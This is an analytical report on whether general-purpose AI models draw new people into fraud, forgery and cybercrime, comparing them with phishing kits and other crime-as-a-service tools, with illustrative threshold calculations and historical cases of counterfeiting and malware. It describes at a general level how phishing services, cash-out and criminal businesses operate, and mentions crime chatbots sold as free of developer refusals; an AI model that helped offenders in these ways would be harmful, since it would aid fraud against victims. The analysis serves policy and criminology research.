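# How general-purpose AI models change who commits fraud, forgery and cybercrime, compared with purpose-built crime tools

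## What is being compared, and who counts as a would-be misuser?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are made for ordinary work such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. The same abilities can help a person defraud strangers, forge a document or break into a computer network. Criminals had long used purpose-built crime tools, which are software or services made and sold for one kind of offence. The most familiar example is the phishing kit, a package for imitating a trusted organisation's website so that victims type in their passwords or card numbers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, police forces, security companies and criminologists have tried to find out whether general-purpose models draw new people into crime or mainly help people who were already committing it. One difficulty is choosing what to compare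 the models with.

### One phishing campaign, two sets of tools

In 2023, an offender without technical training who wanted strangers' bank details could subscribe to LabHost, a website that offered ready-made copies of the pages of banks, healthcare agencies and postal services. The international version cost £200 to £300 a month, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* (2024). Subscribers texted people a link, and victims typed their details into the copied page. The subscriber could then sell the data or use it, for example to talk a victim into transferring money. The last stage, turning stolen data, access or payments into money that is safe to spend, is called cash-out.

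With a general-purpose model, the same offender starts from an empty chat window. The model can draft messages in many languages, write the code for a web page and explain an error, but it does not supply copied bank pages, a mailing system or buyers for card numbers. The offender also faces safeguards, which are the refusals, monitoring, account bans and access limits that a developer uses to hinder misuse. How far the offender gets then depends on knowing what to ask for, and on whether the model only answers questions or works as an agent, running tools and carrying out a series of steps by itself towards a goal.

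The two routes differ most clearly in the range of crimes they can help with. Microsoft describes RaccoonO365, a kit it disrupted in September 2025, as a tool for stealing Microsoft 365 usernames and passwords. A customer who wanted to forge payslips would have needed another product, probably from another seller. A general-purpose model can help with phishing emails, forged payslips and malicious programs under one subscription.

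Kits cover a few steps thoroughly and leave the rest to other suppliers. Tycoon 2FA, on the market since 2023, captured passwords and the extra codes that many accounts require at login. By mid-2025 it accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) explains that Tycoon 2FA's customers still typically relied on other illicit services for mass email delivery, hosting and the sale of access. RaccoonO365 bundled more: email text, page templates and a tool that accepted up to 9,000 addresses a day. A chatbot gives some help with nearly every step of a campaign but completes few of them, though agents complete more.

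General-purpose models are usually cheaper than purpose-built crime tools. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that helped to disrupt Tycoon 2FA, puts the kit's starting price at roughly $120. The main general-purpose chatbots have free versions, and their standard paid plans have usually cost about $20 a month. The kit's price matters little to someone who expects to steal thousands, but it matters more to someone who is merely curious and has to pay before finding out whether the fraud will work.

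A kit's buyer also has to find the seller, often in a private channel on the messaging service Telegram, and can't go to court if the seller takes the money and disappears. Sellers are wary of buyers too. Tycoon 2FA's operator refused to sell access to Microsoft's investigators without a trusted intermediary. A beginner with no criminal contacts could also be refused, but wouldn't need an introduction to open an account with a general-purpose chatbot.

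Possessing a purpose-built crime tool is stronger evidence of criminal intent than having a chatbot account. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence of *Possession etc. of articles for use in frauds* carries up to five years in prison. The Home Office (2006), in its notes on the *Fraud Act 2006*, explains that prosecutors must prove an intention to use the article for fraud, though a general intention is enough. A working copy of a bank's login page is strong evidence of that intention because it has hardly any honest use, whereas a chatbot account does not show it. Material the offender makes with the chatbot may still count as an article, since the law includes programs and data, and the Home Office's examples include draft letters for advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay up front for a reward that never comes.

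The law on supply distinguishes more sharply between the tools. Section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* applies to anyone who supplies an article knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud. Zak Coyne, who created and ran the phishing service LabHost, pleaded guilty to making or supplying such articles and to two other offences. A judge sentenced him to eight and a half years, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reported in *Man who created 'one-stop shop for phishing' jailed* (2025). On the wording of section 7, a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public does not commit the offence merely because some of its customers are fraudsters.

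Phishing-kit customers leave a record of their crimes with another criminal, and police can seize it. After police took over LabHost in April 2024, 800 users received a message showing that the Metropolitan Police knew how much they had paid, how many sites they had accessed and how many lines of data they had received. The developer of a hosted general-purpose model may be able to notice an offence while the offender is still preparing it. The developer of an open-weight model can't supervise use in this way, because the model's files are public and anyone can run them independently. Phishing messages still have to pass through email and telephone networks, whichever tool produced them.

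The last difference is how much users learn from the tool. Kits spare customers from having to learn, and sellers have helped those who got stuck. Coyne gave LabHost's subscribers technical support and advice over an encrypted messaging service. Holman, a student who sold phishing pages, went on supporting his customers after his first arrest, according to the CPS. That help covered one product and depended on one person. A general-purpose model can explain any step to anyone at any time, and a user who has learned how websites or payment systems work can apply that knowledge to a different offence. But newcomers get more than knowledge from other criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, found that new users valued the social connections and sense of community as much as the technical instruction.

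General-purpose AI models and purpose-built crime tools have begun to merge. EvilTokens, a do-it-yourself phishing kit (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*), drew on several AI models. It launched in February 2026, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). Its AI functions summarised and translated stolen email, picked out the employees who controlled payments and drafted messages impersonating people those employees trusted. Microsoft told Greig that criminals used to spend days or weeks searching an inbox for such openings, and that the kit largely automated the work within minutes. EvilTokens still counts as a purpose-built crime tool because its makers built and sold it for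 fraud. Chatbots such as WormGPT, which their sellers advertise as made for crime, also count.

EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, far more than Tycoon 2FA's starting price or an ordinary chatbot subscription. Customers paid this even though general-purpose models were cheap and widely available. The most likely explanation is that they wanted working infrastructure, templates, customer support and freedom from a developer's refusals, which a model alone does not supply.

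### Would-be misusers, novices and the skill threshold

A would-be misuser is a person willing to commit an offence if it becomes feasible and worthwhile. Most users of AI models are not would-be misusers, because no improvement in the tools would lead them to defraud anyone. Would-be misusers may hold back because they lack the skill, the likely gain is too small for the effort, or they expect to be caught. A model that makes up for the missing skill does not remove the other two reasons.

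Only some would-be misusers are novices, meaning people without training or experience in the offence concerned. An experienced burglar and a professional programmer who has never stolen a password are both novices at phishing, but the programmer has much less to learn. Studies that recruit "novices" can therefore reach different results depending on what their participants could already do.

The skill threshold is the least skill with which a person can carry out a given offence using the tools available. The hardest step that the offender cannot hand to someone else sets the threshold for the whole offence. LabHost removed the need to build a convincing website but not the need to cash out. Coyne himself received $230,000 in cryptocurrency, moved it between accounts and had a third party convert it into cash. If cash-out stops a would-be misuser, a model that writes better messages does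 not lower the threshold. The number of people a lower threshold would let in depends on how skill is distributed among would-be misusers.

### What a novice could already buy

Crime-as-a-service is a market in which specialists rent out single parts of an offence to customers. Hughes and colleagues trace its development over four decades. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled hackers built their own tools and broke into company and government networks. The World Wide Web then brought in larger communities, whose younger members, known as "skids", ran other people's tools with little understanding of how they worked. Many tools on sale were hard to use, so a secondary trade developed in helping customers configure them. Producers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. From the 2000s, groups specialised in different steps, such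 as breaking into systems or renting out networks of infected computers. Some operations were staffed by a few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill. Most cybercrime today relies on code, templates and fraud scripts that someone else has already made.

A novice in 2022 could therefore already get substantial help. LabHost had more than 2,000 subscribers, many of them without technical skills, according to the BBC's *Mastermind of 'one-stop shop' fraud website with one million victims jailed*. Uplift is the improvement in what a person achieves with a model, compared with the same person using other resources, so its size depends on what those resources are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 novices can set up a working phishing page with a search engine alone, 60 can do it with a purchased kit and 50 with a general-purpose model. The model adds 40 successes compared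 with the search engine but produces 10 fewer than the kit. A test that gives the comparison group only a search engine would show a large uplift for people who could have bought something better outside the laboratory.

The model should be compared with what the novice could otherwise have obtained. A person with money and criminal contacts could have obtained a kit, but a fifteen-year-old with neither may well have had only a search engine, in which case the larger figure is the relevant one.

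Forum evidence fits the view that ready-made tools are hard to improve on. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 AI-related discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read a sample of more than 3,000. They found that low-skilled users benefited little from AI coding tools compared with pre-made scripts, and that the benefits went largely to people who could already program. Agents have improved considerably since the data ended, so the finding describes those three years more reliably than it describes the present.

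The purpose-built alternatives are changing too. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that phishing kits are becoming cheaper and easier for low-skilled attackers to use. Takedowns do not reliably remove them from the market. Police and companies seized 330 domains belonging to the phishing service Tycoon 2FA in March 2026, but CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the service survived.

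### More offenders, or more offences from each

A new tool can change how many people offend, how skilled they are and how likely the police are to catch them, but these don't necessarily change together. If thousands of novices take up phishing, the average offender becomes less skilled, even though each novice can do more than before. Less skilled offenders may leave more evidence, but investigators also have less time for each case when there are more offenders, so each offender's risk of arrest could rise or fall.

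A count of offences doesn't show how many people are committing them, because the total for a year equals the number of offenders multiplied by the average number of offences each completes. If a thousand offenders complete ten frauds each, the total is 10,000. That total can double through entry, when another thousand people who would not have offended without the tool commit fraud at the same rate. It can also double through a rise in output per offender (the number of offences an existing offender completes in a given time), when the original thousand work twice as fast. Banks and victims would see the same increase in both cases.

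A small number of people using a phishing service can defraud a large number of victims. LabHost's 2,000 or so users defrauded at least a million people in 91 countries, or roughly 500 per user. Tycoon 2FA also had about 2,000 users, by Trend Micro's count, and Microsoft blocked more than 30 million of its emails in a single month of 2025, or about 15,000 per user. If attacks succeed more often, many more people could also lose money without any increase in the number of offenders. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) cites a 450% increase in click-through rates as a sign that AI is making attacks more effective as well as more numerous.

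The distinction affects what governments and developers should do. Safeguards that stop a beginner may barely slow an experienced criminal who can find another tool or do the task by hand. If crime grows because each offender commits more of it, arresting a few prolific people prevents a great deal of crime. If it grows because more people start offending, the police face many more suspects, most of them without a record, and each arrest prevents less.

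Entry is also the harder of the two to prove. A first-time offender who used a general-purpose model might have bought a kit if the model had not existed, in which case the model changed the method but did not add an offender. Counting only people who used a model themselves could also miss some new offenders. Greig reports that investigators found the makers of the EvilTokens kit had built it largely with the help of AI models. If the kit would not have existed without that help, some of its customers may be new offenders who started because of general-purpose models without ever using one.

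## How does a lower skill requirement change how many people can offend?

The number of offenders that a lower skill threshold adds depends on how skill is spread through the population and on how many of the newly capable people are willing to offend. A short calculation keeps the two apart:

offenders = population × share with enough skill × share of those people who are willing

The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates of real crime, except where a source is named.

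### Moving the threshold

In a hypothetical population of one million people, skill at some offence follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most people close to average and very few far from it. About two-thirds are within one standard deviation of the mean. If the offence requires skill 3 standard deviations above the mean, about 1,350 people can carry it out. If a new tool lowers the threshold to 2 standard deviations, about 22,750 can, nearly 17 times as many.

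The average skill of the people who can commit the offence also falls, from 3.28 standard deviations above the mean to 2.37. The original 1,350 now make up only 6 percent of the capable group, so police may see clumsier offenders even though the experts are still there.

Where the threshold starts matters as much as how far it falls. An equal fall lower on the scale, from 1 standard deviation above the mean to the mean itself, raises the capable group from about 159,000 to 500,000. The group only triples, but it gains 341,000 people, compared with 21,400 in the first fall. Difficult offences can therefore show the largest percentage growth in capable people, while easy ones gain far more people. Where a purpose-built crime tool has already lowered the threshold, as LabHost did for fake bank pages, a general-purpose model has less room to lower it further.

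The normal curve is an assumption. Programming skill may well be distributed less evenly, with a large group who have never written any code, a smaller group of trained people, and few in between. Lowering the skill requirement through that middle range would enable few more people to offend until it reached the level of the large group, when it would enable a great many at once.

### Who among the capable is willing?

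If 1 percent of capable people are willing to commit the offence, lowering the skill threshold from 3 to 2 standard deviations raises the number of offenders from about 14 to 228. This assumes that skill and willingness are independent, so people who become capable are as likely to offend as those who already were. The table shows the same change in threshold without that assumption.

| | Willing share of the 1,350 already capable | Willing share of the 21,400 newcomers | Offenders before | Offenders after | Increase |
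|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally willing | 1% | 1% | 14 | 228 | 17-fold |
| Experts less willing | 0.5% | 2% | 7 | 435 | 64-fold |
| Experts more willing | 4% | 0.2% | 54 | 97 | 1.8-fold |

The same tool can therefore multiply the number of offenders by 64 or less than double it, depending on a quantity unrelated to technology.

There are good arguments for expecting experts to be less willing. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. He wrote the expected benefit as

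EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U the value the person places on the outcome. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the average punishment. Becker pointed out that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. A well-paid programmer has both a better alternative to crime and more to lose by it.

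Suppose a fraud takes up all of someone's working time, brings in $3,000 a month and carries a 2 percent monthly risk of a punishment equivalent to losing $50,000. After subtracting the expected punishment of $1,000, the fraud is worth $2,000 a month. It pays better than a legal job at $1,500 a month, but worse than one at $2,500. If a general-purpose model halves the time the fraud takes, a person who could earn $2,500 legally gives up only $1,250 in wages for the same $2,000, so the fraud becomes worthwhile. A tool can therefore make more people willing to commit fraud, including some who already had the skill, as well as making more people able to.

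Besides money, moral restraint and fear of punishment can affect whether someone offends. Becker put a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act" in a catch-all variable with legal income, which allows for moral restraint but doesn't explain it. He represented fear of punishment through the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment. He cited two studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which found that the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than severity did. None of the seven was an online crime. If the pattern also holds online, a would-be misuser who believes that a developer keeps the chat logs may be deterred however much help the model offers.

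The gain can also be smaller than outsiders imagine. *Crime is boring*, a study of the labour behind online crime, describes an industry in which poorly paid contractors do tedious maintenance work. Newcomers may also compete for the same victims, which would lower Y further.

Experts would be more willing to offend than newcomers if people mostly learn the skill because they already intend to use it. West Africa has underground fraud schools, known as Hustle Kingdoms, which recruit and train young men. *Pathways, pressure, and profit* applies the sociologist Robert Merton's strain theory to the case files of one school's convicted owner and students. According to the theory, people who share their society's ambition for wealth but lack legitimate ways to achieve it may turn to illegitimate ones. The students were already willing to commit fraud before they learned how. Where such schools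 are common, many of the most willing people have already found a way to learn the skill, and a general-purpose model would mainly save them the training.

### Opportunity and drift

Becker's approach starts with a person weighing a choice, while the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson started in 1979 with the situation. They argued that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. Burglary and theft rose in the United States after the Second World War even as living standards improved, they argued, because more homes stood empty during the day and more of them held light, valuable goods. In their account, crime could rise even if no more people were inclined to commit it.

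Online, an offender can reach a very large number of targets without being in the same place as any of them. A general-purpose model changes what a motivated offender can do, for instance by letting them write to targets whose language they do not speak. It does not remove guardians, such as a bank's fraud checks or a suspicious relative. Under routine activity theory, a lower skill threshold produces few extra crimes where guardians are strong and many where they are weak, so the same tool could affect two kinds of fraud quite differently.

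Both theories treat the motivated offender as a fairly settled type. Goldsmith and Brewer (2015), in *Digital Drift and the Criminal Interaction Order*, instead adapt the criminologist David Matza's idea that young offenders drift between lawful and unlawful behaviour without committing themselves to either. They argue that the internet makes drift easier because it lets people limit their involvement with a criminal group, and because it lets them teach themselves, so they depend less on a group.

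General-purpose models extend the second of these, since a curious person can now get patient instruction without meeting another offender. If drift is common, the people willing to offend are a changing group rather than a fixed share of the population, and many of them would offend once or twice and stop. A tool that takes ten minutes to try would reach more of them while they were willing than one that takes a month to learn. But people can also drift out of offending. A person with no criminal friends has less to draw them back after a first failure, and Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers came to the forums largely for company. Holt, Brewer and Goldsmith add in *Digital Drift and the "Sense of Injustice"* that policing and the courts affect how offenders see their own conduct, so the official response to a first offence may influence whether there is a second.

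### An offence as a chain of steps

Most offences consist of several steps, and a person may be good at some and poor at others, so a single skill threshold is a simplification. If an offence has five steps and the offender has a 50 percent chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. A general-purpose model that raises three of the steps to 95 percent lifts the total to 21 percent. Raising those three to 100 percent would lift it only to 25 percent, because the offender still has a 50 percent chance at each of the other two.

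Such steps do seem to remain. *SoK* (2026), a review of how advanced models affect the security of critical infrastructure, finds that these models help at many stages of a cyberattack, but that attackers still need access to the target, a way to validate their work and operational judgement. In fraud, the step that remains is probably cashing out the proceeds.

By the same arithmetic, a tool for one step and a model for many steps can suit different offences. If an offence has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, a purpose-built crime tool that makes one step certain doubles the overall chance to 6.3 percent. A model that raises every step to 58 percent does slightly better, at 6.6 percent. If one step instead has a 5 percent chance and the other four have 90 percent, the overall chance starts at about the same level, 3.3 percent. A tool that raises the hard step to 90 percent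 brings the total to 59 percent, whereas a model that perfects only the four easy steps brings it to 5 percent. Broad, moderate help is therefore more useful when the difficulty is spread across the steps, while a tool for the hardest step is more useful when the difficulty is concentrated there.

Buying help also raises the cap. If someone has a 50 percent chance of managing a step alone and an independent 50 percent chance of finding a competent supplier, they have a 75 percent chance of getting the step done. If this holds for both untouched steps, the cap rises from 25 to 56 percent. Crime-as-a-service and general-purpose models therefore complement each other as often as they compete, since each can provide what the other lacks.

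Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, which is what Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked their experts to estimate in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. If failure is a matter of luck, an offender with a 3.1 percent chance per attempt has a 47 percent chance of at least one success in twenty tries. But an offender who fails because they don't know how to do something will still fail on the twentieth try. Models can explain what went wrong, which helps a persistent offender get past some of these failures.

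The number of steps also affects which kind of offender carries out successful attacks. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, studied this for the release of a biological agent, with actors ranging from hobbyists to governments. They assumed that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak, and that greater power raises the chance of success at each step. In their calculation, if a release happened, the likely perpetrator was a powerful actor, even though weak ones were far more numerous. As the number of steps fell, weak actors quickly became the more likely perpetrators.

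A simpler example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each step, 10 strong actors each have a 90 percent chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes by 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

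A model that reliably performs a step for the user in effect removes it from the chain. Removing two of the five steps shifts most of the successes from experts to weak actors, even though nobody's own ability has changed. Sandberg and Nelson noted that one step much harder than the rest could overturn this result, and Montague (2023) stresses the point in a reply to them. In the three-step case, if weak actors have only a 0.1 percent chance at one of the steps, their expected successes drop from 10 to 0.1, and experts again account for most of the successes.

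### Help that levels and help that multiplies

A tool can help the least skilled offenders most, or the most skilled. If a novice completes no frauds in a month, a middling offender completes 4 and an expert completes 20, a tool that levels skill might raise the first two to 5 and leave the expert at 20, so the novice gains most. A tool that multiplies skill might double everyone's output, to 0, 8 and 40, so the expert gains most and the novice gains nothing.

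If AI models narrow the skill gap between novices and experts, more people should start offending, a growing share of suspects should have no criminal record or training, and the sophistication of an attack should become a poor guide to the person behind it. If models widen the gap, output per offender should rise fastest among people who were already skilled, and the number of offenders should change little. A single tool may do both, depending on the task. Translation narrows the gap because it helps fraudsters who cannot write the victim's language far more than those who can. Help with complicated software may widen it if users have to spot the model's mistakes before they can use the result.

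Opinions differ on which effect is stronger. Trust and safety professionals, who deal with abuse on online platforms, mostly described levelling in interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026). One expected to "see more individual fraudsters coming out", although participants thought that sophisticated attackers would benefit too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that an attack's complexity no longer reflects the attacker's sophistication. It cites cases published by AI developers, including North Korean workers with minimal coding ability who kept engineering jobs at large companies. These cases show that a model can make up for missing skill, but they can't show how often it does, because they leave out novices who gave up.

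*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a forecast for 2026 to 2028, leans towards multiplying. It cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that only highly capable actors are likely to use advanced models fully in the near term. It predicts that most small criminals will rent services that skilled people have improved with AI, rather than become advanced hackers themselves, an effect it calls "capability packaging". This seems the most plausible of the three positions because it allows one effect to cause the other. A model multiplies what a few competent developers can build, and the product they sell levels their customers' skill. The EvilTokens phishing kit followed that pattern.

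Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently favour either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers across nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. At the AI capabilities of late 2025, amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase in expected harm. For ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, they estimated that more offenders would target small firms but hardly any more would target large ones. This is what one would expect if AI brought the skill needed to attack small firms within more people's reach, but not the skill needed to attack large ones.

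Newcomers can also lower the average success rate even if AI helps every attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes in its estimates of AI-enabled losses that AI draws less skilled people towards the hardest kinds of intrusion and that most of them fail, so the extra attempts succeed less often than those of established attackers. The number of successful attacks could then grow while the success rate falls.

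### From a first offence to a criminal business

Someone who can commit an offence once may still be unable to make a living from it. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercrime as entrepreneurship with six stages, and a lower skill requirement directly affects only one of them.

1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible at all. Phishing for bank details needs customers who bank online.
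2. **Barriers to entry** include skill, equipment and contacts. This is where the threshold calculation applies.
3. **Paths to scale** turn an occasional success into a steady business, for example by automating the work or renting it out as a service.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow that growth. Hughes and colleagues name the dull logistical work of administration, cash-out and customer management as a key barrier for many criminal businesses.
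5. **Defenders** may be absent, ineffective or badly placed to respond, which lets the crime continue to grow.
6. **Saturation** sets the final limit, as offenders run short of victims, infected computers or customers.

A tool that removes a barrier to entry can bring in many beginners who then get stuck at the remaining bottlenecks. In that case, the number of people attempting crimes would rise much more than the amount of money stolen. A model that takes over bookkeeping and customer service might instead let existing gangs grow without bringing in anyone new.

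Criminal start-ups are also short of capital. Anderson and colleagues observed on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital and has to fund new products from its profits, so it runs a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". For such a gang, replacing a hired programmer with a cheap AI subscription could matter more than any gain in the founder's skill.

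Hughes and colleagues describe two limiting cases. In the milder one, which they call "vibercrime", coding assistants lower the barrier and bring in more people, who produce a glut of fragile, poor-quality products, but the structure of the business stays the same. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", agents automate the work of a whole gang and one person can run it. They offer both as ways of interpreting early evidence, not as forecasts. The extreme case would undermine the calculation at the start of this section, because that calculation counts people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* qualifies its own estimates in a similar way, noting that with fully autonomous attacks a single actor could launch orders of magnitude more attempts, and that the volume of attacks might depend on the AI's capabilities instead of the number of people using it.

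### The data each part would need

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would take a different kind of evidence for each part of the calculation.

| Part of the calculation | What would measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with access to both the tool and suitable targets | Offenders and victims are often in different countries |
| Spread of skill | Tests of relevant skills in a representative sample | Students and professional hackers are easier to recruit than ordinary people |
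| Skill threshold, with and without a model | Trials in which people of known skill attempt realistic tasks with different tools | Researchers can't ethically run a whole offence, least of all cash-out |
| Willing share at each level of skill | Confidential surveys, combined with offenders' education and work histories | People conceal their intentions, and court records cover only those caught |
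| Success at each step | Records of failed attempts as well as successful ones | Offenders rarely publish failures, and victims may not notice them |
| Attempts per offender | Customer records seized from criminal services | One person may hold several accounts, or several people may share one |

Murray and colleagues faced most of these gaps. Their risk models multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They report that data on actors and attempts are sparse because criminals do not publish the size of their organisations or the number of campaigns they run. For one type of ransomware attack, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For the other eight types, they used a language model to simulate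 five different experts. Where both kinds of estimate were available, the simulated experts' figures for quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

"Volume uplift" combines the number of actors with the number of attempts each makes. It is useful to a company that wants to know how many attacks to expect, but it doesn't show whether additional attacks come from new offenders or from existing offenders making more attempts. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to follow individual offenders over time and find out what each was doing before the tool became available.

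## What happened when earlier tools put crime within reach of amateurs?

Between the 1990s and the 2010s, counterfeiters, virus writers, phishers and people who wanted to knock websites offline all got tools that were much easier to use. Nobody tracked individual offenders through these changes, so how many were new to crime is uncertain. The evidence is better on what sort of people used the tools, how much damage resulted and which countermeasures worked.

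### Banknotes after the inkjet printer

A convincing counterfeit banknote used to require an offset printing press and a trained operator. In 1995 fewer than 20 percent of the counterfeiting operations that US authorities shut down used digital equipment such as scanners, colour copiers and inkjet printers. By fiscal year 2001 the share had reached 93 percent, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007).

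The council divided counterfeiters into five classes. Primitive counterfeiters altered genuine notes by hand. Professional criminals, some of them trained printers, produced large quantities and distributed them through criminal networks. State-sponsored counterfeiters, such as North Korea's, copied the government's own processes. Petty criminals used home-office equipment with better paper and ink, and intended to keep counterfeiting. Opportunists used equipment bought for a legitimate purpose. Their median age was perhaps 18. They looked up the technique online instead of learning it from a master printer, made a few notes at a time, and spent them in shops or gave them to friends to spend.

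The share of operations could have jumped to 93 percent without more people taking up counterfeiting, if the old counterfeiters had changed machines. The opportunists' age is better evidence that new people took it up. Someone who was 18 in 2005 was eight in 1995, almost certainly too young to have been counterfeiting already, and few teenagers in any period have had a printing press and the training to use it.

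The Secret Service's figures for fiscal year 2005, here in millions of dollars, give an idea of how much each group produced.

| Printing method | Spent in the US | Spent abroad | Seized before use | Share seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printers and copiers (opportunists and petty criminals) | 31.3 | 0.04 | 7.4 | 19% |
| Offset presses (professionals) | 23.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 48% |
| Engraved plates (state-sponsored) | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 51% |

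Opportunists and petty criminals made 56 percent of the fake money spent in the United States. Nearly all the rest came from presses abroad, with only 4 percent from offset printers inside the country. Home equipment had therefore largely replaced domestic offset printing, while foreign professionals carried on much as before.

Police were less likely to intercept digitally printed counterfeits before anyone spent them, probably because professionals build up stocks that a single raid can recover, whereas opportunists print a few notes when they need them. The opportunists' notes ranged from ones printed on only one side to impressive copies that took many hours to make, but shops and banks caught the vast majority at or near the first sale.

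Counterfeit money is also unusually easy to profit from, because the offender only has to spend it. This helps to explain why cheaper printing alone was enough for teenagers to start counterfeiting. Spending the money also exposes them, since they have to hand the evidence to a cashier. The Secret Service told the council that its conviction rate for counterfeiters was above 90 percent. That rate presumably covers only people who had been charged, so it doesn't measure how many opportunists went undetected. The council suggested publicising it to deter young people.

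The main defence was to make notes harder to copy. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) already included a chart of $20 notes made with inkjet printers, and noted that Interpol rarely came across counterfeits of currencies with sophisticated security features. The United States issued redesigned $100 notes in 1996 and $20 notes in 1998, both with watermarks and colour-shifting ink. Manufacturers built colour copiers that shut down when they detect parts of a banknote's design. Many copiers also print a hidden code that links each copy to the machine that made it, according to *Counterfeit Currency, Technology and the Manufacture*, an encyclopedia entry. Adobe added banknote detection to Photoshop, its image editor, in 2003.

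The redesigns did not keep amateurs out, since 93 percent of counterfeiting operations were digital three years after the new $20 note appeared. But they gave cashiers more to check, which limited what each attempt could earn. Professionals also benefited from the new technology. Cheaper printing, easier purchasing and better communication allowed them to expand dramatically at minimal cost, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006).

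### Virus generators and rented malware

In February 2001 a 20-year-old Dutchman, Jan de Wit, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It arrived as an email attachment disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. De Wit had made it with a generator that an Argentine programmer had put online, so he did not have to write the code. The worm clogged email systems around the world but did not destroy files. De Wit gave himself up within days, and a Dutch court sentenced him to 150 hours of community service.

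His case is famous because the worm spread so far and he confessed, so it is a poor guide to how often such amateurs were caught. It does illustrate a weakness of ready-made tools. Worms from one generator share much of their code, so an antivirus company that can recognise the shared code can block many of them at once.

By the 2010s, criminals were renting such tools instead of downloading them. An exploit kit uses flaws in a web browser to take over a visitor's computer and install whatever program the customer supplies. Grier and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, analysed 77,000 malicious web addresses and, in a sealed-off environment, ran the programs they delivered. They found that only a handful of kits were spreading 32 families of malicious software. One kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29 percent of the addresses.

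The kits' customers no longer needed to understand browser flaws, but they still had to find a malicious program, attract visitors and make money from the infected computers, so they were not necessarily beginners. The kits' developers mostly built on other people's discoveries. Hughes and colleagues note that new classes of vulnerability rarely come from the criminal underground, which is better at adapting what academics, security companies and governments have already developed.

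Russian police arrested Blackhole's creator in 2013. The kit soon fell out of use, and its customers moved to rivals. The trade suffered more lasting damage when browsers began to update automatically and dropped the insecure add-ons, such as Flash, that the kits had relied on.

Other rented malware has proved hard to shut down. In June 2026, Europol and national police forces acted against three such services, including StealC, which steals saved passwords, and recovered 27 million stolen login credentials (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Less than five months later, StealC was again one of three targets in an operation that seized 235 servers and found another 6.4 million credentials (Abdullahi, 2026, *Europol Takes Down Three Malware Networks, Uncovers 6.4 Million Stolen Credentials*).

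### Phishing kits that robbed their users

Years before subscription services such as LabHost, criminals could download phishing kits for free. In *There Is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna (2008) examined free kits from underground sources and kits collected from live phishing sites. The kits often contained hidden code that sent a copy of the stolen details to a third party. The researchers concluded that the kits victimized both the people who typed in their details and the inexperienced phishers who had set up the pages.

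This arrangement benefited a kit's author because beginners sent the messages, put up the fake pages and risked arrest, while the author collected stolen data from all of them. An experienced programmer could read the code and remove the trap, so the author mainly cheated the people who needed the kit most. The new entrants therefore raised the output of someone who was already committing the offence.

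A beginner who had lost the data to the kit's author might also find that the cards had already been used or the accounts blocked. Free kits could therefore draw many novices into crime without making it profitable for them. This may be one reason customers later paid LabHost hundreds of pounds a month.

### Attacks for a few dollars a month

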